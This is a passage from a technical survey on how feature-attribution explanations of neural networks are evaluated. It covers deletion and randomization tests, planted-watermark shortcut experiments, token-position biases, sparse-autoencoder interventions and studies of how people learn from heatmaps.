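- sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone), where lower is better

Suppose one explanation of the output 2 is "x3" and another is "x1". Removing x3 lowers the output by 1, while removing x1 doesn't change it, so "x3" scores better on comprehensiveness. But x1 alone produces an output of 1, which is 1 below the original, while x3 alone produces 0, which is 2 below, so "x1" scores better on sufficiency. They don't always conflict, since the explanation "x2" scores at least as well as the other two on both measures.

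Infidelity tests the attributions as numbers. A program changes the input by some amount I, uses the attributions φ to predict the drop in output, and squares the error:

infidelity = average of [ φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)) ]²

A lower score is better. Whoever runs the test has to choose which changes to average over. In the running example, they could remove each feature in turn or each pair of features.

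| Attribution | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, two features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.67 |
| Integrated Gradients (1/2, 5/6, 2/3) | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Shapley values (1/2, 1, 1/2) | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The ranking reverses completely, even though the function, input and attributions stay the same. Single removal is perfect on the changes that define it but ranks last on the others.

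### Conflicts that better measurement can't remove

Shanklin and colleagues proved their result about opposite rankings with a function of four on/off features whose output is 20 when all four are present. Adding a feature never lowers the output, so the conflict doesn't depend on an erratic model. They compared three attributions. For the measures that need a set of features, they used the two highest-ranked ones.

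| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution correctly lists how much the output drops when each feature is removed alone, so its infidelity is 0. Yet features 1 and 2 by themselves produce only 1 of the 20 units, because removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, even though removing them separately lowers it by only 2 and 1.

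The paper then rewrites eight published criteria in a common form. Each consists of a choice of altered inputs, a rule for what counts as a favourable response, and a way of combining the responses. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the criteria mostly test different claims. One claim is that the output depends on certain features, another is that those features are enough for the output, and a third is that the explanation's numbers predict how the output will change. It is rarely stated which claim an explanation makes, so they want the person running the test to choose the claim based on how the explanation will be used, and to report and justify that choice.

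Their worked example is the notice that a US lender sends to a refused applicant. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that groups related features into factors, computes Shapley values against an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4 but have no effect separately, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are then 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason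 to check it.

Ranking by single removal would solve this case but fail in another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with x1 and x2 in the capped sum, single removal credits neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave the choice of ranking method open. They do argue that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the rejected applicant fell short of it. The bank's illustration used a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor.

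Their diagnosis fits the running example, where every output is exact but the measures still disagree. It is less clear whether the diagnosis covers the choice of what replaces a missing feature. They allow that this choice may sometimes cause measurement error instead of reflecting a legitimate difference in purpose.

### Removing and retraining

In a deletion test, a network may lose confidence only because a photograph covered in grey squares resembles nothing in its training data. This is a problem because the test relies on the output falling due to missing information. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) mention in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that a program can also search directly for the order of removals that changes the output most. That order gets an excellent score because it disrupts the prediction, but it may reveal little about how the network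 arrived at it.

In 2019, Hooker, Erhan, Kindermans and Kim proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", to deal with the unfamiliar inputs. It has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training, validation and test data.
2. Remove a fixed share of the pixels from each image, starting with the highest attributions.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
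4. Measure its accuracy. The further it falls, the better the explanation method.

Because the new network was trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in accuracy can no longer be due to the images being unfamiliar. Many popular methods did no better on this test than removing pixels at random.

ROAR tests a different network from the one being explained. For the earlier classifier that recognises dogs by the lawn, a faithful map marks the lawn. ROAR removes the lawn and trains a new network, which learns to recognise the dogs themselves. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful map gets a bad score. ROAR therefore measures whether any useful information remains in the data, rather than whether the map shows what the original network used.

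Cai and colleagues identify another cause of bad scores. Removing the features with the highest attributions first leaves all those with negative attributions in place, and these can still be highly informative. For example, if pointed ears raise the score for "cat" by 1 and the score for "lynx" by 3, they make "cat" less probable, so their attribution to the probability of "cat" can be negative. But once the other evidence has been removed from the pictures used for retraining, the ears may be the best remaining sign of a cat.

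A proposed variant of ROAR keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, so higher accuracy after retraining is better. In one example with Integrated Gradients and 90% of the pixels removed, keeping the top pixels gave over 20% higher accuracy than removing them, as ROAR does. When the pixels with the largest attributions were instead removed regardless of sign, accuracy was 6% lower than after random removal. Much of Integrated Gradients' poor result under ROAR therefore came from how the test treats signs.

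Keeping pixels doesn't remove the basic objection, because a new network trained on the dogs alone will do well even if the map that marked them is unfaithful. Cai and colleagues' most restricted version freezes the original network and retrains only its final classification layer. It is about 100 times faster than full retraining when it uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds. It also stays closer to the original network, because the layers that extract features don't change. However, it can still give a map a high score for marking something that those layers detect but the original final layer didn't use.

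### Randomizing the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, kept the image the same and replaced the network's learnt weights with random ones. A saliency map that depends on the learnt weights should then change substantially, and one that stays the same can't help anyone find errors in the network.

In their main procedure, cascading randomization, they replaced the weights of the top layer with random values, then those of the next layer as well, and so on down to the input. They did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. After each stage, they compared the new map with the original using rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity. In separate tests, they randomized only one layer at a time and left the others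 intact.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's trained weights were randomized, so these methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Their maps stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation between absolute values stayed high. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, a change that someone looking at an unsigned heatmap would have missed.

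Random weights change the size and sign of most attributions, but a black pixel still gets zero because the method multiplies by the input value, which is zero for black. The black background of a handwritten digit therefore stays blank and the digit stands out, whatever the network has learnt.

In the second experiment, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Because these labels were unrelated to the pictures, the networks could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new pictures. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels, and Grad-CAM's became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit. Maps from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed sign in many places but kept the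 digit's shape, so an analyst could have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues explained the resemblance using a tiny network that slides one 3-by-3 filter over a picture, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine surrounding ReLUs are active. Across an even patch of sky, the same ReLUs are active around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active ReLUs changes, and the map shows a line there even if the filter's weights are random. The researchers suggest but do not prove that something similar happens in deeper networks.

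This is a warning against judging maps by eye, because edges usually coincide with objects and a viewer can easily mistake them for the reason behind the prediction. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of evaluation methods, notes that the test works for heatmaps and any other kind of explanation whose similarity can be measured.

### Does the verdict depend on the task?

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) objects that an unchanged map may be correct for both the trained and the random network. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so that is all either network can respond to, and a good method might highlight it in both cases. ImageNet photographs have a weaker version of this problem, since they often show one centred object.

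They therefore built tasks in which a trained network should rely on something different from what a random one relies on. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, some pictures of digits also contained a rectangle or a circle, and one network learnt to identify the digit while another learnt to identify the added shape. Each was right 99% of the time. For photographs, they put two small pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by whichever picture came from a chosen group of five classes. The network reached 77% accuracy on this task.

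Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, because its maps marked the object that determined the label, while the maps from a random network marked both. The plain gradient also passed, so the test did not distinguish between the two methods. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the original ranking may partly reflect the choice of pictures, and that passing may be too weak a requirement to separate good methods from bad ones.

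Their example maps for two methods show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learnt, which the 2018 results had seemed to rule out. Because the evidence is limited to these examples, it doesn't show how often the method works.

The type of network matters as well. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad, to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored by eye how much the maps changed under randomization. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5, but both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. Guided backpropagation scored high on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method has nothing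 to modify and returns the plain gradient. The exact scores mean little, since the study used only 15 detections and a subjective scale, but a method's result on one architecture clearly can't be assumed to hold on another.

### Faults in the measurement

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that randomization and deletion tests give conflicting rankings of explanation methods. Using three networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches that each method ranked highest in each photograph. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered the output much more than blurring those chosen by the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than all three of those methods on the randomization test.

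One reason is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which Adebayo and colleagues used to compare maps. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

(2·σAB + C) / (σA² + σB² + C)

where σAB measures how far the two maps rise and fall together, σA² and σB² measure how much each varies, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, σAB is about zero and so is the factor. Pure noise therefore looks like a map that has responded perfectly to randomization. Gradients of deep networks are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness. Padmanabhan and colleagues found the opposite error in Faster R-CNN, where a checkerboard pattern in the maps raised the SSIM even though the pattern had moved.

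Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues proved a result about units with random weights. It implies that if one group of inputs is ten times as strong as another group of the same size and contributes positively, the weaker group matches its contribution at most about 3% of the time. Many modern networks also have connections that skip layers. In one of these, ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomizing a single layer remained clearly correlated, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong about the network.

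Binder and colleagues agree that explanations should depend on the model's weights. They recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomizing the weights changes a method's explanations at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. Smooth MPRT averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the picture before comparing, and it randomizes from the bottom up. Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of maps altogether. It measures the entropy of the attribution values, which is high when they are spread evenly over many different sizes, and computes

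(entropy after randomizing all layers − entropy before) / entropy before

A positive result means that the explanation became more complex after the network's parameters were randomized, as Hedström and colleagues expect of a faithful explanation.

The repairs changed the rankings. Under Efficient MPRT, guided backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. Smoothing hurt gradient-based methods most and slightly narrowed the gap between methods. No method was best on all the networks. Efficient MPRT also usually gave random attributions a lower score than the original test did, as it should. In some settings, however, LRP's ε-rule, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad scored even lower than random attributions.

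Hedström and colleagues then evaluated the tests themselves, checking whether scores stayed stable under slight disturbances of the input or the network and changed under severe ones. They combined the results into a reliability score from 0 to 1. In all 16 combinations of network and explanation methods, at least one of the new versions beat the original, though often by less than the variation between runs. The original scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the best result for any version was 0.74. The explanations from every method, including guided backpropagation, changed to some degree under randomization, so all the methods passed the simple yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

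### What a pass or a failure establishes

Passing a randomization test shows very little about whether an explanation is faithful to the model. For example, a program could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and draw the resulting noise as a heatmap. Any change in the weights would produce an unrelated map, so the program would pass even though its maps explain nothing.

A failure is more informative if the comparison includes signs and the network's outputs have changed. A map that looks the same for a trained and a random network can't show what training added, so it won't help a developer find learnt errors on that kind of picture. But the map may still mark pixels that matter. Guided backpropagation could do well in Binder and colleagues' deletion test and badly under randomization because the outline of the main object affects the output of almost any network.

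Deletion results support a narrower but firmer conclusion. If the output drops sharply when a program blurs the marked patch, the network's output for this picture depends on that patch, at least when blur replaces it. The test measures this dependence directly, so the result holds even if the method that suggested the patch is unreliable. If the output doesn't drop, the patch may be irrelevant, or another part of the picture may supply the same evidence, as x2 does when x1 is missing. Removing both parts together can distinguish these cases, but only if someone thinks to test that pair.

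A good score also doesn't show that the method would reveal a shortcut nobody suspects, such as a watermark. To test that, researchers need a network they already know relies on a shortcut.

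## Experiments in which the right answer is planted

The best-known case of a heatmap exposing an unsuspected shortcut involves photographs of horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a deep neural network with an older kind of model, a Fisher vector classifier, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. A Fisher vector classifier summarises local patterns in a picture and passes the summary to a linear classifier. The two models recognised horses about equally well, with an average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older model. The network's LRP heatmaps centred on the horse and rider. For some pictures, the older model's heatmaps centred on the lower left corner, which contained a photographer's watermark. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this watermark,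 which nobody had noticed for almost a decade.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they removed the watermark from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the watermark onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, it classified the picture as a horse. Removing the watermark left the deep network's output almost unchanged. The heatmap had shown what to edit, but only the edits proved that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark.

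They also wrote a program that sorts a whole dataset's heatmaps into groups. It revealed that the deep network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding added to make the pictures square. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they checked heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

In the horse case, LRP may have marked the watermark because the classifier relied on it, or because a watermark is bright and has sharp edges. The deep network's maps didn't highlight it, which favours the first explanation, but the researchers used different LRP rules for the two models. A better test would use one method and the same pictures to compare networks that differ only in whether they learnt the shortcut.

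### Making sure the model uses the planted feature

Researchers can create such networks by planting a shortcut. They add a feature, such as a watermark, to the training pictures of one class, train a network, and check whether the explanation marks the feature. A weakness of this design is that the network may ignore the planted feature and rely on the original content. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, found this problem in an earlier experiment with dogs and birds, where the background always matched the animal. A model trained on those pictures was accurate on the background alone and also on the animal alone, so an explanation that marked the animal could have been correct, although the experimenters had assumed that a correct one would mark only the background.

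Zhou and colleagues address this by first assigning new labels at random, as if by coin toss, so that nothing in the original pictures predicts them. They then add the watermark to every picture with a positive label. A model that ignored the watermark would have less than a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of getting 95% of 200 test pictures right.

Another check is to add the planted feature to new pictures that a model assigns to other classes, and count how often the model switches to the class that went with the feature in training. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) treat a model as reliant on the feature if it switches more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switches less than 10% of the time.

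In text, removing a cue without changing the meaning takes more work. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied models that judge whether one sentence contradicts another. The word "never" is much more common in contradictions in the training data, but that doesn't show that a model uses it. To test this, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove such cues while preserving the meaning, and measured how much the prediction changed. By this test, the language model BERT relied on nine of the ten cues that predicted the label in the data, and RoBERTa, a similar model, relied on six. If an example contained several cues, the rewrite normally removed them together, so the effect measured for one cue may include the effects of others.

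### One watermark, three training sets

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran the comparison that the horse case lacked. They took 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs and made three versions of the dataset. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so the watermark did not help predict the class. The third version had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

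They measured accuracy by the chance that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture.

| Training pictures | Tested on confounded pictures | Tested on balanced pictures | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks did best when the watermark predicted the class and much worse when it didn't, so they had learnt to rely on the watermark. The balanced networks did equally well on all three.

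Clark and colleagues then computed attributions for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, two versions of LRP, and deconvolution, the forerunner of guided backpropagation. They divided the average absolute attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole picture. If the attributions showed what the networks had learnt about the classes, this ratio should have been high mainly for the confounded networks. In all three settings, it was about 2 for pictures with the watermark and about 1 for those without. An edge detector that uses no network gave a similar pattern.

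The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45–67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method. Whether a network had trained on confounded or balanced pictures explained only 2–3%. Every method gave the watermark slightly more weight in the networks trained on confounded pictures, but the difference was far too small for someone looking at one heatmap to notice.

The training setting explained more of the variance (8–31%) when the comparison included the networks that had never seen a watermark. These networks' maps gave the watermark more weight than the other networks' maps did. Someone searching for learnt shortcuts would want the reverse, but the result does show that the maps depended on the network.

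Another experiment reversed the colour code, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The pictures looked the same and the retrained networks were about as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP now gave the light watermark less weight than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same in the confounded and balanced settings. This is probably because these methods multiply by the pixel value, which is small for light pixels under the reversed code. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave the watermark more weight.

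A study of brightness gave similar results. The researchers darkened half the animal pictures and lightened half the vehicle pictures in one training set. The scores of networks trained on this set dropped from 0.97 to 0.64 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Four of the five methods gave the brightness channel more weight in lighter pictures and less in darker ones, whatever the network had learnt. The fifth, deconvolution, gave brightness extra weight in altered pictures only when brightness had been a clue in training.

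Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions mainly reflect how visually prominent features are, largely independently of the model. Their evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because a watermark can affect a network's output without being a clue to the class. A balanced network may use the watermark to infer what lies underneath, and the networks trained without watermarks were less accurate on images that had one. By the definition of faithfulness used here, a map that marks the watermark for those networks isn't necessarily wrong.

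Taking absolute values also removed information. A confounded network should treat the watermark as evidence for "dog", so signed attributions might have distinguished it from a balanced network. In the randomization tests, the signs of Integrated Gradients changed much more than the absolute values did. The study used one type of network and default settings, including a zero baseline. It didn't test Grad-CAM, LIME or the plain gradient.

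Even so, with these methods at their default settings, an unsigned heatmap that highlights a watermark doesn't show that the network learnt it as a shortcut, though such maps are often read that way. Lapuschkin and colleagues' conclusion about horses holds because they tested it by editing the pictures.

### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

In practice, a developer often doesn't know which shortcut to look for. Adebayo and colleagues planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They tested four attribution methods by comparing each map with an ideal one that marks only the planted feature. They measured the similarity with the SSIM index, which is 1 for identical maps. The table gives the results for the tag, on pictures that contain it.

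| Method | Hand X-rays, reliant model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dogs, reliant model | Dogs, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the model relied on it. On the dog pictures, the normal model's plain gradient map was even closer to the ideal one than the map from the model that relied on the tag. These false alarms are more troubling than the highlighted watermarks in Clark and colleagues' balanced networks, because adding the tag rarely changed a normal model's prediction. Known faults in SSIM make small differences unreliable, but the large scores for normal models are hard to dismiss. When a model relied on the blurred background, none of the methods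 reliably revealed it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

A user who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at pictures without one, where a map has no tag to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from shortcut-reliant and normal models on such pictures and concluded that the maps would not alert a user. This is less clear from their numbers, because the maps did differ, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But a developer normally has no shortcut-free model to compare against, and a difference between two maps wouldn't reveal its cause.

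They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using a dog classifier. Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training examples, or scores from TCAV, a method that measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. A control group saw only predictions.

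Without a warning, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 3 with every type of explanation and 4 in the control group. The explanations may have made people more cautious, but not cautious enough to reject the model. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two types of explanation. TCAV can test for a tag only if someone thinks to test for it, so its success depended on someone already suspecting the shortcut.

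### When nothing else predicts the label

Zhou and colleagues made a stricter test by training 100 networks to separate pairs of similar bird species after replacing the true labels with random ones. The planted feature was a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue within part of the picture. Because the labels were random, the 70% of networks that exceeded 95% accuracy must have relied almost entirely on the planted feature, so it should receive nearly all the attribution.

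None of the five methods tested, which included Grad-CAM and LIME, consistently gave the altered area close to 100% of the attribution. SHAP did best, giving the area an average of 69% when it covered 40% of the picture, compared with the 40% a random map would have given. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the planted feature, the area's share of the attribution rose consistently only in SHAP's maps of watermarks.

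The methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence. If only positive pictures have a watermark in the corner, a network can predict "negative" because the corner is empty, and a correct map should then mark the empty corner. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted attribution to that area as correct in both classes. LIME can grey out a watermark but can't add a missing one. A method that works well on positive predictions may thus give users a misleading reason for negative ones.

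They used the same design to test attention weights in a recurrent text classifier. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was over 97% accurate, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. The articles could still have been important, because in a recurrent network they can also influence the output through neighbouring words.

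Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before explaining a real model. The developer first trains a model that must use a known feature, then checks whether the explanation method marks it. If the method fails, that is a good reason not to use it for that kind of feature. Passing is weaker evidence that the method works, because the maps in Adebayo and colleagues' study also marked tags that the model didn't use. A dry run should therefore also include a model that ignores the feature.

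### Preferences for words and positions

An experimenter can also remove every useful clue and see which tokens still receive high attributions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer model, ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas, with random labels. The models could only guess on new sequences. The researchers applied six attribution methods to ten training runs of each model and recorded which token ranked first. With no bias, each position should come first equally often.

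They measured departures from this even pattern on a scale from 0 to 1. The plain gradient's attributions usually depended most on position. On sequences of full stops and commas, it scored 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, where it gave much more weight to the start of the text. LIME scored 0.23 and 0.07. On average, ModernBERT's attributions depended less on position than BERT's did, but more on which token was being scored.

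Kamp and colleagues attribute the bias to the methods instead of the models. Part of it must come from the methods, because different methods ranked different tokens first for the same model. But some of these attributions may be faithful, because a model may still respond to a token, such as the first in its input, even when random labels make every token useless for prediction.

The same problem affects the finding that sufficiency and comprehensiveness failed to detect the bias. Both measures stayed near zero for every method. They track the probability of the correct label. That label was random here, so any rises and falls caused by removing a token would tend to cancel out.

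In a more natural test, the models learnt to recognise statements about causes with over 98% accuracy. Each text had three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and was shown with its sentences in all six orders. If only the content of a sentence mattered, the top-ranked word would come equally often from each position. For BERT it came somewhat more often from the last sentence, especially in texts without causal statements. A developer who sees highlights cluster at one end of a text can shuffle the sentences in the same way to check whether the highlights move with the sentences.

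### Interventions on features inside a language model

Attribution methods can score a network's internal features instead of its inputs. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites one layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. People can interpret many of these features. An experimenter can switch a feature off or strengthen it and measure the effect on the output. The measured effect serves as the right answer for checking the attribution scores.

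Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with film reviews and GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the features whether a review was positive, then explained the probes with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. For the interventions, they strengthened one feature at a time and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

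On a nonlinear probe, the three methods agreed with one another fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.20 to 0.28, and they didn't reliably predict the direction, so agreement between methods was a poor guide to what an intervention would do. The weights of a linear probe predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

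The researchers also edited reviews so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, in 79% of cases SHAP ranked a feature whose activity had changed above one whose activity hadn't. When they deleted a sentiment word, it did so in 52% of cases, close to chance. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar difference between the presence and absence of a watermark.

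This test compares attributions that explain the probe with interventions that change GPT-2. A feature can help the probe recognise positive reviews even if GPT-2 hardly uses it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The weak correlations show that explaining a probe is a poor way to predict GPT-2's behaviour, but they don't show that SHAP was unfaithful to the probe.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, avoided this mismatch by computing gradients of the language model's own output. In one example, the model Gemma 2 had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and a method ranked features by how they vary with the output. Switching off the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but switching off the 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient closely predicted both results.

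Guo and colleagues chose that example afterwards, but their larger tests agree with it. They used four combinations of language model and autoencoder and counted only features that had some effect when switched off. The gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a probe. Their probes read only the last token, so they predict no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the text, which may help explain why they scored below 50%. The tasks differ from Xie and Al-Moubayed's, but the gap between gradient and probe suggests that the choice of what to explain was a major reason for the weak correlations in the film reviews.

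## Experiments on what people learn from explanations

A faithful explanation helps only if the reader draws the right conclusions from it. Researchers have tested readers in several ways, and how well explanations appear to work depends heavily on what the researchers measure.

### What the experiments measure

In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output. The result means little if the explanation reveals that output. LIME's weights and constant term, for instance, add up to an estimate of the output, so a person may score well by adding them without learning how the model behaves. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, criticised earlier experiments for using explanations that give away the output. They also noted that people can succeed by guessing the true label. If a classifier of film reviews is right 90% of the time, anyone who can tell a positive review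 from a negative one will predict 90% of its outputs correctly.

Other experiments measure joint decisions, in which a person sees the model's answer and makes the final choice. This is closer to how models are used in practice, but accuracy can rise only because people defer to a model that is better than they are, or stay the same because they already knew the answers.

Some researchers record how often people accept the model's outputs (reliance) and, in particular, how often they accept wrong ones (overreliance). Someone who rejects every output shows no overreliance but gets no benefit from the model either, so researchers have to compare how often people accept wrong outputs with how often they accept correct ones. Ratings of trust or satisfaction are the easiest data to collect, but they measure how plausible people find the explanation.

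### Heatmaps that are wrong by a known amount

Testing whether more faithful explanations lead to better understanding is hard with a real network, because nobody knows exactly how faithful its heatmaps are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating the AI. They made each 200-point curve by adding a random walk to a 30-point feature, which was a peak in class A and a valley in class B. The simulated AI always gave the true class. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the one that determined the class.

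A fully correct heatmap marked the feature's position but not its direction, so participants still had to look at the curve there. For the less correct heatmaps, the researchers shifted the marked region sideways until 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped the feature. All the heatmaps had the same colours, noise and smoothness.

Each of the 200 online participants saw only one kind of heatmap. They predicted the AI's answer for 20 curves, with feedback after each, and then for 20 more without feedback. Both classes were equally common, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

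| Overlap with the feature | Participants | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 0.690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 0.625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 0.544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 0.525 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Between 70% and 55% it fell by only 0.019, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 0.10, which would mean two more errors in 20 predictions. They interpret this as a threshold below which further errors in the heatmap make no difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 0.066 and a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.148 to a gain of 0.017.

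The pattern may reflect a floor on scores instead of a threshold in how people use heatmaps. People who guess still get about half the answers right, and the mean at 70% was already so close to chance that it could hardly fall much further at 55%. The estimated drops from 100% to 85% and from 85% to 70% were similar, at 0.066 and 0.081, so the data also fit a steady decline that ends when nearly everyone is guessing.

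Participants' scores were also split, which the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others stayed near chance. When the heatmaps were only 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Errors in the heatmap mainly reduced the number of people who learnt to predict the AI at all.

Even among the 23 successful participants, only 12 named the right pattern. Nine named a different one and two named none. These 11 may have learnt to use the heatmap without understanding the AI's rule, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words. The format itself was also a difficulty, since 23 people across all four groups described only the highlighted regions and not the curve underneath.

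It isn't clear where real methods would fall on this scale. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with random labels, the best method placed an average of 69% of its attribution on the altered area that determined the label. This suggests that errors of this size can occur in practice, although it's a different measure from Baer and colleagues' overlap. Baer and colleagues' experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether a 70% correct heatmap is worse than none. Because the simulated AI was always right, the results also don't show whether a correct heatmap would help people notice a shortcut.

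### Earlier tests of whether people can predict a model

Hase and Bansal designed their experiment so that participants could not do well by using shortcuts. The participants, 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions about neural networks. The networks either classified film reviews as positive or negative or predicted from a person's record whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

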